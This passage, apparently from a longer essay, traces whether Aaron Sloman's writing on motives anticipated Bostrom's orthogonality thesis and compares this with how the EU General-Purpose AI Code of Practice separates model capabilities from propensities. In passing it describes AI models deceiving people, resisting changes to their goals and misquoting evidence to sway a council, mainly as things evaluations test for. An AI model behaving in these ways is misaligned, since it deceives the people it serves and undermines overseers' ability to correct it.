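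Sloman needs to claim only that an animal could turn the object over without being rewarded for it. A designer could get the same behaviour by giving the animal an internal reward for exploring, and we might be unable to tell the two animals apart by watching them, but this wouldn't show that the behaviour requires a reward. A weaker objection is that turning the object over must itself be rewarding, or the animal wouldn't bother. But if we count the achievement of any goal as a reward, "all motives serve rewards" becomes true by definition and no longer explains where motives come from.

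Sloman also argued that reasoning needs a separate source of control. From "This tile is a square", for example, a theorem prover can validly infer "This tile is a square or it is raining", "This tile is a square or it is snowing", and so on without end. The rules of logic permit all these inferences but don't determine which ones the program should make, when it should stop or what it should do with the results. Something else has to determine these, such as a request to prove a particular theorem. He had made a related point in 1978, when he wrote that a creature with no wants, preferences, reflexes or strategies for making decisions would have no basis for deliberating or acting.

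The 2009 argument comes closer than the 1984 chapter to the later distinction between capabilities and goals. It separates the mechanisms that produce motives from those that reason about how to satisfy them, whereas the 1984 list only has entries for both. It also gives a reason to expect the two to be partly independent. If a mechanism can create a motive that serves no reward and no other goal of the system, a designer could install mechanisms for many different motives without changing how the system reasons.

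Even so, Sloman's argument is about where motives come from, while Bostrom's is about which goals can accompany which levels of intelligence. Someone could accept that a generator produces the animal's curiosity and still think that a much more intelligent animal would reason its way to different final goals. By 2009, other writers were also already discussing the motives of advanced machines. Bostrom cites a 2008 chapter by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the mistake of expecting alien minds to have human desires, and two papers from the same year by Stephen Omohundro on the drives that advanced AI systems would be likely to share. The 2009 paper is useful for understanding Sloman's view, but it isn't evidence that he was decades ahead.

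### Testing what a model can do and what it tends to do

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, makes a similar separation for practical reasons. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter lists a model's capabilities and its propensities (tendencies to behave in certain ways) separately among the possible sources of serious risk. The capabilities include long-term planning, learning new tasks and using tools. The propensities include acting against what people intend and resisting changes to the model's goals.

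Capabilities and goals call for different tests. To find out whether a model *can* deceive someone, a researcher might tell it to try, give it as much help as possible and record its best performance. To find out whether it *tends* to deceive people, she would give it ordinary work in which a lie would be useful and count how often it lied without being told to. A model might deceive people skilfully in the first test and never lie in the second. The second kind of test is necessary because a test of skill alone would give the two council agents the same score.

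The Code's list of capabilities overlaps with several of the 1984 dimensions. Learning new tasks roughly corresponds to the distinction between fixed and re-programmable systems, and a system's reasoning about itself roughly corresponds to self-awareness. Using tools and controlling physical equipment relate to connection with an environment and perhaps to movement. Long-term planning would usually require a system to delay goals and revise plans. Manipulating people often depends on modelling what they believe, although a system could also do it without modelling anybody, by learning phrases that work.

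Most of the dimensions about internal processing have no counterpart in the Code's lists, which don't classify models by whether they are serial or parallel, or by whether their states are quantities or structures. This makes sense for a document about risk, because a dangerous plan is dangerous whichever kind of system produces it. But the two lists therefore do little to explain why a model has an ability or a tendency, and Sloman's second survey was meant to provide that kind of explanation.

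Meta-motives, which are motives about motives, do not fit clearly into the Code's scheme. A model that resists changes to its goals might have a meta-motive to keep them. The Code lists this resistance as a propensity, but having any meta-motives at all depends on a capability. A model could be able to represent and protect its goals and never do so. It might also resist a change only because it had learned to repeat refusals, without having any meta-motive.

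A propensity isn't the same as a goal either. The Code counts a model's tendency to make up facts as a propensity, and a model can make up facts without aiming to mislead anyone. If the agent in favour of the bypass misquoted the flood survey in 3 letters out of 100, that rate would measure a tendency, but it wouldn't show whether the agent was careless or trying to deceive the council. We would need further tests, such as checking whether the errors usually helped its case. Sloman's phrase "behavioural dispositions" is therefore closer to the Code's propensities than to Bostrom's final goals.

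### What would count as evidence of influence

None of these resemblances shows that Sloman influenced the later distinction. Bostrom begins his paper by imagining a space of all possible minds, which sounds much like the title of Sloman's chapter, but he doesn't cite Sloman. The missing citation is only weak evidence against influence, since Bostrom could have picked up the idea from other people. Yampolskiy cites both the chapter and Bostrom's paper, in separate parts of his survey, and doesn't suggest that one led to the other.

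There is better evidence that the phrase itself was influential. Shanahan credits Sloman with it but uses it to ask about consciousness, so his acknowledgement isn't evidence that Sloman influenced the distinction between capabilities and goals. Ball reports that several leading AI researchers now think the chapter had a catalytic effect, but Sloman told Ball that his thinking on these matters had largely been ignored. Both could be right if people took up the phrase and paid little attention to the dimensions.

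The best evidence that Sloman influenced the orthogonality thesis would be a draft, letter or interview in which Bostrom said that Sloman's treatment of motives had helped him separate intelligence from final goals. A chain of citations could also establish influence if another author credited Sloman with this particular point and Bostrom took it from that author. Citations for other points wouldn't be enough. A historian would also have to consider whether Sloman and Bostrom drew on a common source. Hume separated belief from motivation more than two centuries before either of them wrote, and Bostrom names him.
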